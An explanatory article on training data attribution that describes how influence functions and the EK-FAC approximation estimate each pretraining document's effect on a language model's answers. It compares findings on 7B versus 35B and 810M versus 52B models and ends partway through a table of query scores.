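# How dependence on specific pretraining documents changes between a 7-billion and a 35-billion-parameter language model

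## What does it mean for an answer to depend on a pretraining document?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one small piece of text at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. Those probabilities come from training on an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and code, and some of these texts did more than others to make a particular answer likely. Training data attribution is the field that tries to identify those texts. One question in this field is whether the link between an answer and particular texts changes as models grow.

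### Parameters, tokens and nats

The size of a model is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A "7B" model has about seven billion, and a "35B" model has five times as many. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers feed the model a corpus, a collection of texts cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token a little more probable. This goes on for billions or trillions of tokens. The model keeps no separate copy of the corpus, so each text affects it only through those small shifts. Developers usually fine-tune the model afterwards on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions.

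A pretraining document can be a whole web page or book, or a fixed-length slice of text, such as 512 tokens, which is roughly a page of print. A query is a prompt together with the completion whose probability someone wants to explain.

Suppose a prompt asks which river runs through Hexley, and the completion is "The Orr" (both the town and the river are invented). If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5 and then "Orr" a probability of 0.4, the completion has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This product becomes very small for long completions, so researchers take its natural logarithm, which turns the multiplication into a sum: ln 0.5 + ln 0.4 = −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61. This is the completion's log-probability. Without the minus sign, it is the completion's information content, 1.61 nats. A nat is a unit like the bit, but uses natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2. Information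 content increases as probability falls, and is zero for a completion with probability 1.

### Dependence as a counterfactual

To say that an answer depends on a document is to make a claim about a training run that never happened. Imagine that the developers had trained the same model on the same corpus minus that one document. If the answer would then have been less probable, the document supported it. If the answer would have been more probable, the document counted against it. The influence of document *d* on an answer is therefore:

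ln p(answer, after training with *d*) − ln p(answer, after training without *d*)

If leaving out a newspaper report about Hexley would cut the probability of "The Orr" from 0.2 to 0.1, the report has an influence of 0.69. A cut from 0.02 to 0.01 gives the same figure, because influence is logarithmic and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain that an influence of 1 multiplies the probability of the whole completion by *e*, about 2.7. They consider adding a copy of a document rather than removing one, which to a first approximation changes the log-probability by the same amount in the opposite direction.

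Long answers contain more nats than short ones, so raw scores are hard to compare across answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) divide each score by the number of nats in the completion. For the newspaper report, that gives 0.69 / 1.61, or about 0.43 per nat.

A model can learn a fact from a document without its answer depending on that document in this sense. If fifty pages say that Hexley lies on the Orr, the model learns the fact from those pages, but removing one of them barely changes its answer. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured a closely related effect. They trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and compared models trained on a given text with models that were not. Next-token accuracy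 on an unusual article in capital letters was 0.65 higher for the models trained on it. For a templated notice about stock options, which had many near-copies in the corpus, the difference was less than 0.04.

The imagined second training run also has to be specified precisely. Training involves chance, in the starting parameters and in the order of the data, so even a rerun on an identical corpus can give a different model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing distributions of possible models. In a small regression example, removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run, which comparing averages would have missed. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add that influence is undefined until someone specifies the behaviour of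 interest, the change to the data and the way the model responds to that change. On a simple image classifier, where they could compute the effects accurately, removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the same examples, so two influence rankings can disagree without either being inaccurate.

Nobody can retrain a model with billions of parameters once for each of millions of documents, so researchers estimate each document's effect with influence functions, formulas that need only the finished model and its training data. The accuracy of these estimates is a separate question from what they measure.

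### Four things that can change with size

"The larger model depends less on its documents" could mean several things. An invented example shows how these meanings differ. A small model and a large model have both trained on the same ten documents, and both give "The Orr" a probability of 0.2. The numbers given for the documents are their influences, and for simplicity none is negative.

| Document | Small model | Large model |
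|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry: Hexley stands on the Orr | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| News report: the Orr floods Hexley | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| List of other towns and their rivers | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Essay on why towns grow beside rivers | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Angler's guide to the Orr, without Hexley | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Hotel listing for Hexley, without the river | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Football report about a player named Orr | 0.24 | 0.01 |
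| Quiz about foreign rivers | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Soup recipe | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Software manual | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Magnitude is how much each document influences the answer. It averages 0.10 in the small model and 0.05 in the large one, so by this measure the large model depends half as much on each document. Concentration is the share of the total influence that comes from the top-ranked documents. In the same table, the top two documents supply 44% of the influence in the small model and 68% in the large one, so by this measure the large model depends more on a few texts.

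Identity is which documents those are. The small model's top two are the football report and the angler's guide, and the large model's are the encyclopedia entry and the flood report, with no overlap. Recognisability is whether a reader who looks at a highly ranked document can see why it matters. It rises with model size in this example, because an encyclopedia entry on Hexley is clearly relevant to the question, while the footballer shares only a name with the river.

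None of these four has to follow from the others. Swapping the large model's scores for the encyclopedia entry and the flood report with its scores for the recipe and the manual would greatly reduce recognisability without changing magnitude or concentration. Halving all of the small model's scores would reduce only magnitude.

The documents behind a correct answer can be hard to recognise because they often don't state the answer, as Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) show in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They distinguish documents that entail a fact, meaning that they state or imply it, from documents that influence the model's answer. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the passage they ranked as most influential was the credits of a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the answer linking Cadillac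 to Detroit, it was a blurb for a comedy and gaming podcast, which they regard as noise. Noise doesn't explain the whole difference, however, because sentences picked out by their influence method improved a model's answers more than sentences that state the fact. One extra training step on the influential sentences raised an 8-billion-parameter model's probability of the right answer by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.52% for the sentences that state the fact.

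### Two opposed expectations

One good reason to expect a larger model to depend more on individual documents is that it has more room to store them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7B model could store about 3 gigabytes and a 35B model about 16, though this extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

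A model's capacity also affects what it retains from training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted new tasks into the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. They propose that in a small model, constant updates from common material overwrite what the model learned from a rare text before a similar one appears. A larger model has already learned the common material, so those updates are weak and what it learns from rare texts can accumulate. On this view, the larger model may be the only one to learn a fact found in three obscure documents, and its answer then depends on those three.

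If larger models learn more through general patterns, the influence on each answer should instead be spread thinly over many texts. A model that has learned a rule no longer needs any particular example of it. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that equation. Thousands of worked sums contributed to the ability, and losing any one of them would hardly matter. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the most influential passages should include near-copies of the answer if a model splices together training text, but should share only a theme with the answer if the model uses higher-level concepts.

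Both expectations can fail. A larger model can store more without each document having more influence. If it learns Hexley's river from a single mention, the second and third mentions add little, and removing any one of the three leaves the answer almost unchanged. A larger model may also generalise more slowly. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) compared models from the Pythia family on a fixed amount of data and found that the larger models memorised faster but were slower to extend what they had learned along a taxonomy, a tree of categories.

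The two expectations can also both be right, but for different kinds of question. A model can subtract by applying a general rule, but no rule would let it work out which river runs through Hexley, so it would be odd if the same trend held for both.

### Model size is not data size

A "bigger model" has often also been trained on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper, recommends increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. A 7B model would then get 140 billion tokens and a 35B model 700 billion. If the 35B model depended less on each document, the reason might be its size, or it might be that each document made up one-fifth as large a share of its training data. Many developers now train small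 models on far more text than this ratio suggests, because a small model costs less to run, so differences in training data could make the effect of size look either larger or smaller than it is.

Corpus size is also different from the number of training tokens. Chang and colleagues' corpus had 160 billion tokens, but their models trained on 320 billion because each document was used twice.

A standard formula for a model's average prediction error, which Huang and colleagues take as their starting point, keeps the two kinds of size apart:

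L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, L₀ is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. More data shrinks only the last term. A smaller model could therefore make up part of a larger model's advantage with more text, but not all of it.

Model size and corpus size have opposite effects on memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted the same passages in the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters and corpora of 100 or 500 billion tokens. The 8B model memorised the passages less well when the corpus was larger, but it memorised them better than the 1B model did when both were trained on the same corpus. Comparing only the small model on the small corpus with the large model on the large one could therefore have shown a rise, a fall or no change in memorisation.

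A fair test of model size therefore keeps the data the same, which is why the work of Ruis and colleagues is the central evidence. They compared a 7B and a 35B model from Cohere's Command R series, both trained on the same data. For each model, they estimated the influence of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical reasoning questions. Thirty-six of the prompts were the same for both models. Because the models share their training data, a difference in corpus can't explain any differences between them. Chance still could, since there is only one trained model of each size and a second run of either might have come out somewhat differently.

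## How is a document's influence on an answer estimated?

Influence functions estimate how a model's parameters would shift if one document counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the probability of the answer. This avoids retraining the model without each document in turn, which would take 5 million training runs per model for the sample that Ruis and colleagues studied. Grosse and colleagues put the cost of a single run in the millions of dollars. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

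### From a document's weight to an answer's probability

Training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N documents. The loss L(z, θ) is the negative log-probability that the model gives to document z, so a lower loss means a better prediction. To study one document, z_m, add its loss once more with a small weight ε:

J(θ, ε) = (1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z_m, θ)

When ε = 0, this is the ordinary training objective. Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N removes the document. θ*(ε) denotes the best parameters for a given ε.

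At a minimum, the objective has zero slope in every direction:

(1/N) Σ ∇L(z_i, θ*) + ε ∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter. Since the equation holds for every small ε, the derivative of its left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 this gives:

H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training objective: how quickly its slopes change as the parameters move. Rearranging gives the first-order change in the parameters:

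dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

The last step goes from the parameters to the answer. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. By the chain rule:

df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

The influence score combines the query gradient ∇f, the inverse curvature H⁻¹ and the document gradient ∇L. Multiplying the score by 1/N gives the estimated change in the answer's log-probability from adding one copy of the document. A document scores highly if the parameter changes that make it more probable also make the answer more probable. The score is higher still if those changes barely affect the loss on the rest of the training data, because the curvature is then low.

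### A worked example

Suppose ten documents name the river in the invented town of Hexley. Eight name the Orr, and two wrongly name the Lenn. A model with a single parameter θ gives "Orr" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and training brings p to 0.8, the share of documents that name the Orr. The query gradient is then 1 − p = 0.2, and the curvature is p(1 − p) = 0.16. The document gradient is −0.2 for a document that names the Orr and 0.8 for one that names the Lenn.

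For an Orr document, the formula gives −0.2 × (1/0.16) × (−0.2) = 0.25, and dividing by the ten documents gives an influence of 0.025. This example is small enough to check the estimate by retraining. Adding a ninth Orr document moves p to 9/11 and raises the log-probability by 0.022, while removing one of the eight moves p to 7/9 and lowers it by 0.028. For a Lenn document, the estimate is −0.1. Adding one lowers the log-probability by 0.095, and removing one raises it by 0.105. The model predicts a mistaken document worse than a correct one, so here its gradient, and therefore its influence, is four times as large.

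Adding up the scores of many documents is less reliable, because each score describes a small change with everything else still in the training data. Removing all eight Orr documents would lower p from 0.8 to zero, since only the Lenn documents would remain. The Orr documents' combined score of 0.2 corresponds to a drop to only about 0.65.

A model with two parameters shows why curvature matters. Suppose the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.25 for the second, and the query gradient is 1 for both. With the sign of the loss gradient reversed, document A has a gradient of 1 for the first parameter only, and document B has a gradient of 0.5 for the second only. Multiplying the query and document gradients gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.5. Dividing these scores by the curvature gives A 0.25 and B 2, so B ranks first. The rest of the training data barely constrains the second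 parameter, so a single document can change it a lot.

### Networks without a unique optimum

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that there is only one. Large networks usually violate both assumptions. If a network's output depends only on the sum of two parameters, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output. The curvature in that direction is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so it can curve downwards in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the classical formula as undefined under these conditions.

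Researchers nevertheless used adjusted versions of the formula on neural networks, and the results often disagreed with retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why. They removed single training examples from image classifiers and compared the estimated change in test loss with the change after retraining. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was −0.55 when retraining started from scratch and 0.22 when it started from the finished parameters. But the estimates correlated at 0.98 with a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. For a larger network, ResNet-20, the three correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81, in the same order.

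The proximal Bregman response function starts from the finished parameters θˢ, whether or not they are optimal, and describes how they respond when someone changes ε in a new objective:

(1/N) Σ D_i(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z_m, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

D_i is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction for training example *i* has moved from the finished model's prediction. For a language model, minimising it amounts to training on the finished model's own predicted probabilities instead of the actual next tokens. The term with λ penalises movement in the parameters themselves. Both penalties are zero at θˢ and never negative, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out. The finished parameters are therefore optimal for this objective when ε = 0, and the earlier derivation works again:

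dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θˢ)

G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which approximates the curvature by treating the model's outputs as linear in the parameters. This curvature is never negative, so adding λ in every direction makes the matrix invertible.

An influence score for a large model therefore estimates what would happen if the finished model were adjusted slightly to fit one document, while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to where they were. This differs from retraining without the document. Bae and colleagues consider it more useful in one respect, because when training stopped early, retraining from the finished parameters mostly shows the effect of training for longer. Grosse and colleagues, however, expect the method to miss learning in which many parameters reorganise together, and they did not test how well the response function captures what happens in training.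 A document that helped build a general skill early in training could in principle have a low score at the end.

### EK-FAC: an affordable approximation of curvature

G has a row and a column for every parameter. For a 7B model, that is about 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. Both main studies therefore approximate G with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

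The method first treats the network's layers as independent. This sets to zero every entry of G that links parameters in different layers, leaving one block per layer. The blocks are still enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries.

EK-FAC shrinks the block by approximating it with two small tables, called Kronecker factors. The gradient for each weight is the layer's input at one end of the connection multiplied by a slope at the other end. EK-FAC assumes that inputs and slopes are statistically independent, so it needs only one table of average products of inputs (1,000 × 1,000) and one of average products of slopes (4,000 × 4,000). Multiplying every entry of one table by every entry of the other, an operation called the Kronecker product, approximates the whole block. The two tables together have 17 million entries.

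The eigenvalue correction reduces the error from that assumption. A curvature table has a set of directions, its eigenvectors, and an amount of curvature along each, its eigenvalues. EK-FAC takes the directions from the two small tables but measures the curvature along each one separately, using gradients from sampled passages. This adds 4 million numbers in the example, for a total of 21 million, or 5.25 for each weight in the layer. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports better influence estimates with the correction, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw no clear improvement and used the uncorrected version, K-FAC.

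Ruis and colleagues fitted EK-FAC on 100,000 pretraining documents, which meant estimating about 70 billion numbers for the 7B model and 320 billion for the 35B model. To save memory, they split each small table into two blocks for the 7B model and four for the 35B model. On a model with 124 million parameters, scores computed with two blocks correlated at 0.95 with a fuller calculation, and scores computed with four blocks correlated at 0.93, so the approximation may be slightly worse for the larger model.

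Damping adds λ to every eigenvalue before inverting. Without damping, directions with almost no curvature would dominate the scores, but too much cancels the benefit of measuring curvature. In the two-parameter example, a λ of 10 changes the curvatures from 4 and 0.25 to 14 and 10.25. Document A then scores 0.071 and document B 0.049, which restores the ranking from the plain gradients. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, traced facts in a 560-million-parameter model and found that influence functions did little better than a plain comparison of gradients at their highest damping value. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to one-tenth of the average eigenvalue, and Ruis and colleagues report a damping factor of 0.1.

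### The cost of leaving out attention

Both main studies also compute influence only through the feed-forward layers and treat attention as fixed. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, feed-forward layers process each token separately and alternate with attention layers, which move information between tokens. Grosse and colleagues justify leaving out attention by noting that feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there.

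Bao and colleagues tested EK-FAC with and without attention parameters on a very small language model, which had 1.18 million feed-forward parameters and 0.39 million attention parameters. For each of ten test passages, they ranked 500 training examples by estimated influence and compared the rankings with those from a slower iterative method that solves for the inverse curvature more directly. EK-FAC's rank correlation with the slower method was 0.612 with attention included and 0.523 without it. A plain product of gradients had a correlation of 0.219.

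Using only the feed-forward layers lowered the correlation from 0.612 to 0.523, a relative drop of 14.5%. Ruis and colleagues conclude that attention contributes only 14.5% of the total influence, though it has 25% of the parameters, but a drop in correlation does not measure a share of influence. The experiment does show that the feed-forward layers alone give a usable but noticeably worse ranking, in a model thousands of times smaller than the 7B model. How much is lost by leaving out attention could also depend on the type of question. Ruis and colleagues cite research that locates some forms of reasoning in attention, so their scores may miss more for mathematical questions than for factual ones.

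### Scoring millions of documents

Once EK-FAC is in place, most of the remaining compute goes to the document gradients. Each one requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so scoring an entire corpus for a single query would take about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This filter requires little compute, but it discards passages related to the query only more abstractly, which are some of the most interesting ones.

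Query batching avoids that bias. A document's gradient is the same for every query, so researchers can compute it once, compare it with many queries and then discard it. They first multiply each query gradient by the inverse curvature and store the result. They then multiply each document's gradient by all the stored results. Storing these takes a lot of memory, because each one is as large as all the feed-forward layers together.

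Low-rank compression makes the stored queries smaller. It approximates a large table of numbers with a few pairs of lists, each pair describing one pattern across the rows and columns. With 32 pairs, a table of 1,000 by 4,000 shrinks from 4 million numbers to 160,000. Grosse and colleagues found that this compression caused negligible error in a 52-billion-parameter model. Ruis and colleagues used a faster version, and the scores had a correlation of 0.96 with uncompressed ones on their 124-million-parameter test model. Even with compression, memory limited them to about 80 questions per model.

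The researchers also had to sample the documents, so they drew six from every training batch to resemble the full corpus and cover all stages of pretraining. They took the answers and query gradients from the fine-tuned models, but computed the document gradients and curvature on the models before fine-tuning. The scores therefore leave out whatever the fine-tuning examples contributed.

Each score covers the whole completion. For a mathematical question, this includes the written working and the final result, so a document can score highly by making the wording of the steps more probable. A score of 1 corresponds to multiplying the completion's probability by about 2.7 and would be unusually high. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest scores for eight queries to their 52B model and found none above 1 and few above 0.1.

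### How accurate are the estimates?

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function rather than retraining, which would have taken too much compute and is not what the scores approximate. Their largest test used an 810-million-parameter model, five queries and 500 training passages. They approximated the response function by running many optimisation steps on its objective. EK-FAC correlated with the response function about as well as LiSSA, an established but far slower iterative method, and better than a plain product of gradients. This supports the shortcuts in the calculation, but it can't show whether the response function matches the effect of real training.

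Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a model, removed the fine-tuning examples with the highest estimated influence on 50 validation questions, then fine-tuned it again from the same starting point and measured how much worse it became. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples at random, or the top examples according to TracIn, which here compares gradients without using curvature. They averaged each result over five runs.

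| Test | Examples removed | Random | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, 124M model (perplexity, higher is worse) | 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP reading questions, 7B model (accuracy) | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE multiple-choice questions, 7B model (accuracy) | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The highly ranked examples clearly mattered more than random ones, but the advantage over TracIn is less certain on the accuracy tests. On DROP, it is about as large as the variation between runs, and when Ruis and colleagues removed 1,000 examples, TracIn did marginally better, lowering accuracy to 0.49 against 0.50. They suggest that curvature matters more in longer training, and on these two tests they trained for only one pass through the data.

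These tests also differ from the comparison that the method has to support. They used fine-tuning examples rather than pretraining documents, the 7B model was Cohere's older Command 2, and none of them used a 35B model. Removing the top-ranked examples shows that the ranking is informative, but not that a score of 0.2 reflects twice the effect of a score of 0.1. Comparing the size of scores between two models requires scores to be proportional to effects in this way.

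Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by retraining GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data and another without any sentence they could find that either had a particular grammatical pattern or linked the two names in a fact. They then checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences in cases that only the first model got right. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results had the right pattern. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, and for facts it was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in the other.

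The low figures for facts are not necessarily errors. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact contained only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. When a name was fairly rare, the researchers had removed those sentences as well, so the sentences may have helped teach the model the fact.

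## Does each document count for more or for less in the larger model?

In a blog post about their study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimate that the documents that most support a factual answer count for nearly twice as much in the 35B model as in the 7B model. For mathematical answers, they found a smaller and less certain difference. Grosse and colleagues, who measured something different, published scores that seem to show the opposite trend, with the top passages scoring several times lower in a 52B model than in one with 810 million parameters.

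### The design of the two studies

Ruis and colleagues wanted to know whether language models retrieve the answers to mathematical questions or work them out, and the comparison between sizes was a by-product. Each model answered 40 factual questions, 40 mathematical questions and 20 controls. The researchers scored the influence of 5 million documents on each of the 200 answers, which came to a billion scores.

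The researchers chose mathematical tasks on which a model answered at least 80% of 100 trial questions correctly. The 7B model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B model solved linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. Each task had 20 questions, so half of each model's mathematical questions were of a type the other model did not get. Even so, the arithmetic had to be limited to numbers from 0 to 20 and positive answers, and no question in any task could have a fraction as its answer.

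For each model, the researchers picked 20 factual questions that it answered correctly and 20 that it got wrong. The 35B model's set contains more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. Sixteen questions appear in both sets.

Ten controls resemble the factual questions and ten resemble the mathematical ones, but all of them include their own answers. One gives the name and height of the tallest mountain on the planet Zog, then asks for both. Another gives the slope of a line as −22, then asks for the slope.

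Each model wrote its own answers, so their completions can differ even when the question is the same. Asked for the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), the 7B model wrote five numbered steps. The last was a needless multiplication by −1, but the final answer was still right. Scores per nat put long answers like this on the same scale as one-line factual answers.

Grosse and colleagues compared four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries included simple sentence completions, code, mathematics and role-play. Many completions came from an AI assistant running on a larger model than any of the four. They used the same completions at every size, so a small model's score may be for text it would rarely produce itself.

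| | Ruis and colleagues | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 7B and 35B | 810M, 6.4B, 22B and 52B |
| Passages scored (512 tokens each) | 5 million | About 5 million for the distribution of scores, at least 10 million for later experiments |
| Answers | Each model's own | The same text at every size |
| Scores | Per nat | For the whole completion |
| Evidence on magnitude by size | Totals for all questions, and ratios for shared ones | Scores of individual examples |

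### Mathematical and factual answers within each model

To measure magnitude, Ruis and colleagues ranked the documents with positive influence on an answer and added up their scores per nat, starting from the highest, to get totals for the top 20% of documents, for example, or for all of them. In both models, most factual answers had higher totals than the mathematical answers at every point in the ranking, though a few had lower ones. Documents with negative influence followed a similar pattern. The gap between factual and mathematical answers was wider in the 35B model.

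The researchers conclude that the models rely less on each document when they reason than when they recall a fact. The control questions partly support this. The mathematical controls had higher totals than the real mathematical questions, so superficial features such as the word "slope" can't explain the real questions' low scores. But the factual controls also had higher totals, even though a question about the planet Zog requires reading rather than recall. High influence per nat is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is retrieving a fact from its training data. The controls' scores could be higher because their answers largely repeat the prompt, which makes them easy to predict and means the influence is divided by a small number of nats.

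The models might instead rely heavily on rare mathematical documents missing from the 5-million-document sample, which would reverse the conclusion. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely. The top-ranked documents were clearly relevant to the mathematical questions, and the sample contained the results of many intermediate steps, though these didn't rank highly. A document also tended to have a similar effect on different questions of the same mathematical type. And it would be strange for a model to need rare texts to subtract and multiply small numbers. Ruis and colleagues don't rule out that some of the missing influence acts through attention, which their scores ignore.

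The totals also varied more among factual questions than among mathematical ones, especially in the 35B model. The researchers infer that factual answers depend on specific, infrequent documents, which a random sample may or may not include. Suppose a sample contains one in every hundred documents. If an answer depends on 100 documents, the sample will include one of them on average, but 37% of the time it will include none. If an answer depends on 10,000 documents, the sample will almost always include between 70 and 130. The total would therefore vary much more for the first kind of answer.

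At least part of this difference has a simpler explanation. The 20 slope questions are identical except for their numbers, while the factual questions cover unrelated subjects. The influence scores of all 5 million documents had a correlation of 0.89 between two slope answers from the 35B model that differed only in their numbers. Answers this similar would have similar totals whether they depended on many documents or on few.

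### Higher scores in the larger model

Ruis and colleagues describe the 35B model's ranked scores as shifted up as a whole, for both factual and mathematical questions. The wider gap at 35B means only that mathematical answers fall further behind factual ones, not that the larger model depends less on each document.

The larger model was tested on more obscure factual questions, which could have caused this shift, since an answer that few documents contain may depend more on each of them. To check, the researchers repeated the comparison using only the 36 questions that both models were given. The 35B model's scores were still larger and still varied more between questions.

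Ruis and colleagues then measured the difference. For each shared question, they divided the 50,000 highest scores in the 35B model, which come from the top 1% of the sample, by those in the 7B model. They did the same with the 50,000 most negative scores, ignoring the minus signs.

| Shared questions | Documents | Average ratio of 35B to 7B scores | Share of scores that were larger at 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
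| Factual | 50,000 most positive | 1.9 | 81% |
| Factual | 50,000 most negative | 0.85 | 20% |
| Slope | 50,000 most positive | 1.3 | 54% |
| Slope | 50,000 most negative | 1.53 | 81% |

The paper doesn't specify whether these scores were paired by document or by rank, but rank seems more likely. Pairing by document would produce far more extreme ratios, because the two models' scores for the same document hardly correlate, and a document near the top of one ranking would usually have a score near zero in the other.

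An invented example shows how the gap can widen while every score rises. Suppose the most positive documents in the 7B model have an average score of 10 units for a factual question and 6 for a slope question. Multiplying by 1.9 and 1.3 gives 19 and 7.8 in the 35B model. The slope question's documents count for more than they did in the smaller model, but their average score falls from 60% to 41% of the factual question's.

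The increase for slope questions, however, is doubtful. Only 54% of the positive scores were larger at 35B. An average of ratios also tends to exceed 1 even when nothing has changed overall. For example, if one score doubles and another halves, the average ratio is 1.25. The increase for factual questions is much firmer, because four out of five positive scores rose.

Negative influence changed differently. Documents that made factual answers less probable had slightly weaker effects in the 35B model, while those that did so for slope answers had effects about one and a half times as strong. Among these documents, the gap between factual and slope questions should therefore have narrowed, although Ruis and colleagues describe the overall plots of negative influence as very similar to those of positive influence. Each document had a stronger effect in the larger model in three of the four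 groups in the table, but the increase is convincing in only two.

The greater variation at 35B may add little to this. If every score doubled, the differences between questions would double too. The variation would indicate that the larger model depends more on rare documents only if it grew faster than the scores.

### Does the larger model learn more from each document?

Ruis and colleagues suggest that the 35B model can learn more from the same documents than the 7B model, mainly for factual questions. This fits the results of Wei and colleagues on planted passages and the proposal by Huang and colleagues about rare texts.

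For factual questions, the positive scores nearly doubled while the negative ones fell by 15%, so the balance shifted towards documents that support the answer. This contrast is the best evidence that something real changed. Many technical differences between the models, such as the number of nats in the answer or the overall scale of the curvature estimates, could multiply all the scores for an answer by the same amount, but that would not make the positive scores rise while the negative ones fell.

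A common multiplier could still have raised or lowered both the positive and the negative scores. If it had doubled all the scores at 35B, the corrected ratios would be 0.95 for the positive factual scores and about 0.43 for the negative ones. Supportive documents would then count for about as much as they did at 7B, and opposing documents for much less. The data therefore support a change in the balance between supportive and opposing documents more strongly than an increase in magnitude.

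It also complicates the comparison that the two models generally gave different answers to the shared questions, although their answers for the capital of Belgium were identical. One model may have been right where the other was wrong, and the ratio would then compare documents that support a fact with documents that support a mistake. With 16 shared factual questions, a few such cases could noticeably change the average.

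A more basic problem with the data-efficiency reading is that greater efficiency could move scores in either direction. It would raise them for facts that appear once or twice but could lower them for facts that appear often, because repeated mentions of a fact make each one less influential.

A low influence score is compatible with thorough memorisation. When Grosse and colleagues gave their 52B model the first half of the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top-ranked passage for the second half contained the whole sentence but had an influence of only 0.009. The top 100 passages all contained nearly the same words, so removing any one would make little difference. For three sentences from the Gettysburg Address, the top passage scored 0.452, although the top 100 passages were also near-copies. Some of that difference may come from the length of the completion, since these scores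 are not per nat.

A better test of data efficiency would sort factual questions by how often the answer appears in the training data. If the larger model learns more from scarce information, its advantage in positive influence should be greatest for the rarest facts and shrink or reverse for common ones.

### Lower top scores at 52 billion parameters

For seven queries, Grosse and colleagues give the scores of highly ranked passages in both an 810-million-parameter and a 52-billion-parameter model. All seven scores are lower in the larger model.

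| Query | 810M | 52B | Ratio of 810M to 52B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's refusal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | 0.681 | 0.126 | 5.4 |
| How economists measure inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 | 2.2 |
| A joke about Canada's prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 | 27 |
| A word problem about selling clips | 0.411 | 0.081 | 5.1 |
| Code for a binary search | 0.149 | 0.015 | 9.9 |
| A plan for making paperclips | 0.910 | 0.075 | 12 |
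| An AI's goal of becoming superintelligent | 0.229 | 0.088 | 2.6 |

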